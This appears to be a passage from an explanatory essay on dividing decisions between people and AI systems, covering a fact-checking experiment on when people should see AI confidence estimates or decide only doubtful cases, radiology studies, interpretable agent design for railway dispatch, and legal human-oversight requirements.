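All this assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on x, not on how the display words x or groups cases. If that is true, designers can measure V once, while showing people exact estimates, and use it to predict how well people would do with untested displays.

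A person who used the estimates perfectly would never do worse than the AI, because they could always copy its answer. So in this model, automation improves accuracy only where people make poor use of the information they have.

Here is an invented example with 100 expense claims, half of them valid:

| AI's estimate that the claim is valid | Number of claims | AI alone is right | Person who sees the estimate is right | Who should decide |
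|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 95% | 88% | AI |
| 40% | 20 | 60% | 70% | Person |
| 60% | 20 | 60% | 70% | Person |
| 95% | 30 | 95% | 88% | AI |

The AI alone would get 81 claims right on average, and so would a person who decided every claim with the estimates on the screen. If the AI decides the 60 clear claims and the person decides the 40 doubtful ones, the total rises to 85.

Now suppose the display hides the individual estimates and V(0.5) is 68%. The number of correct decisions falls from 81 to 68 if the person decides every claim, but only from 85 to about 84 if the person decides just the doubtful ones. Showing the estimates therefore helps much less under the second division of work.

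### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested their method on statements drawn from Wikipedia, some of them false. GPT-4o supplied the estimates without internet access. Participants could look things up online and earned more for accurate answers.

In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements with the AI's exact estimate on the screen. The resulting V was approximately convex. When the estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI alone. But when it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to copy the AI.

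In the second stage, 2,000 other people judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five policies:

| Who decides | What the person sees | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| AI when confident, otherwise the person | The exact estimate | 74.9% |
| AI when confident, otherwise the person | Only the average for the cases people receive | 74.7% |
| The person | One of three levels | 72.5% |
| The person | The exact estimate | 72.3% |
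| The person | Only the share of all statements that are true | 68.9% |

The AI alone was right 73.3% of the time. When people decided everything, showing them the exact estimates raised accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points. Changing only the division of work raised it by almost six points, and with the work divided that way, showing the exact estimates made no significant difference.

People could have ignored good estimates because they distrusted the AI or because they overrated their own knowledge. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would add 1.7 points, while correcting their underuse of the AI's information would add only 0.1. The overconfidence was visible in people's ratings, since 29% of the statements they rated as definitely false were true. Showing more of the AI's reasoning wouldn't obviously fix this, because people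 were misjudging their own knowledge.

In the August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues also used the same V to predict results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model at the time. With web access, the model alone was right 86.4% of the time. The best policy would still pass 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but would gain only 0.4 percentage points over full automation. If people decided every case with the AI's estimate on the screen, accuracy would fall to 83%. These are calculations, not a new experiment, but they suggest that keeping a person in charge of every decision sacrifices more accuracy as the AI improves.

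The participants were amateurs, but professionals can also make poor use of AI advice. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists in which AI assistance brought no average gain in accuracy because the radiologists gave its advice too little weight. Pranav Rajpurkar, who led the research, proposed that the AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing its advice only when they are unsure. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* summarises a broader case for separate roles that he and Eric Topol have made. However, they are still waiting for AI that can handle a radiology practice's routine work, as Rajpurkar says in the Radiological Society of North America's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*.

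The fact-checking results apply much less to ships and power plants. A supervisor there follows one continuous process, in which each decision affects the next, and needs to see plans and reasons as well as a probability. The experiment also counted all mistakes equally, whereas a missed tumour is usually worse than a false alarm. Designers can build such differences into V, but they first have to decide how much worse one mistake is than another.

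The key assumption didn't hold exactly either. People who saw no individual estimates were right 1.6 to 2 percentage points more often than predicted, probably because the statements that were easy for the AI were also easier for them.

Dividing the work differently also creates new tasks, as critics of simple substitution would expect. Somebody has to keep checking a random sample of the cases the AI decides, because otherwise nobody would catch its errors if its estimates became overconfident.

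### What a new division can cost

Splitting an agent into readable parts may make it perform worse. In 2021, Wahde and Virgolin accepted that it was unclear whether such systems could match black boxes on current computers, but they saw no fundamental need to choose between performance and interpretability and called for research on the question. Black-box models have improved greatly since then, so readable systems now have more to match. There is also reason to expect a loss on a railway, because a primitive that finds the fastest detour for each train separately could send two trains onto the same single track. An agent that plans all the trains together could avoid this conflict.

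Directing many primitives could also overload the person. If a disruption requires 20 of them and the dispatcher needs 15 seconds to set up and check each one, the work takes five minutes while trains wait. The granularity criterion includes a rating for this overload, but designers can't be confident in the rating until somebody uses the system under pressure. The dispatcher could save time by storing a sequence that worked and running it with one click, but the stored sequence would be a large agent that nobody checks step by step.

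*Human Tool* (2026) cites research showing that splitting up tasks, assigning roles and monitoring the work are demanding, and that people often fail at them because their attention is limited. It concludes, contrary to Dettling and colleagues, that the AI should direct the work and call on people where it needs their judgement. This would relieve people of coordination but return control of the whole process to a system they may not understand.

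The law may rule out some divisions of work. The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and an organisation that is liable for mistakes may insist that a person approve every case. Designers then can't let the AI decide alone when it is confident. They can still improve the display, and a simple one may be enough, since the fact-checkers did as well with three levels as with exact estimates.

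They can also change how the person spends their time. In four workshops, Faas and colleagues asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's grading of student tests, explaining that university rules required human oversight. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as focusing on borderline grades or on the AI's known weaknesses. An interface could support this by putting those answers first, though the organisation would have to check whether glancing at the rest satisfies the rules.

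### Choosing between the two remedies

Where designers can score individual decisions, they can compare the remedies directly by measuring, at each level of the AI's confidence, how often the AI is right alone and how often a person is right with the best available display. If the person does at least as well at every level, only saving time can justify automation, and a better display is the safer choice. If the person does worse when the AI is confident, the evidence favours letting the AI decide those cases, provided that its confidence is calibrated, the law allows it and someone keeps checking samples of its decisions.

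Work in control rooms can rarely be scored so neatly. There is stronger support there for improving the display than for dividing the work differently when the person has the time, skill and authority to act but lacks a specific piece of information. There is also good support for a better display when the person knows something the agent doesn't, as when operators rejected plans because they had seen a newer intelligence report.

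Giving the agent smaller units of work is worth trying when people can't follow the agent even with a good display, the work breaks down into steps with checkable results, and people have time to direct each step. The support for this approach is mostly theoretical so far, so a simulator is the right place to try it first.

Some jobs meet none of these conditions. If an agent makes 100 decisions an hour, the law requires a person to review every one, and each review takes a minute, the organisation needs a second reviewer or a slower agent.
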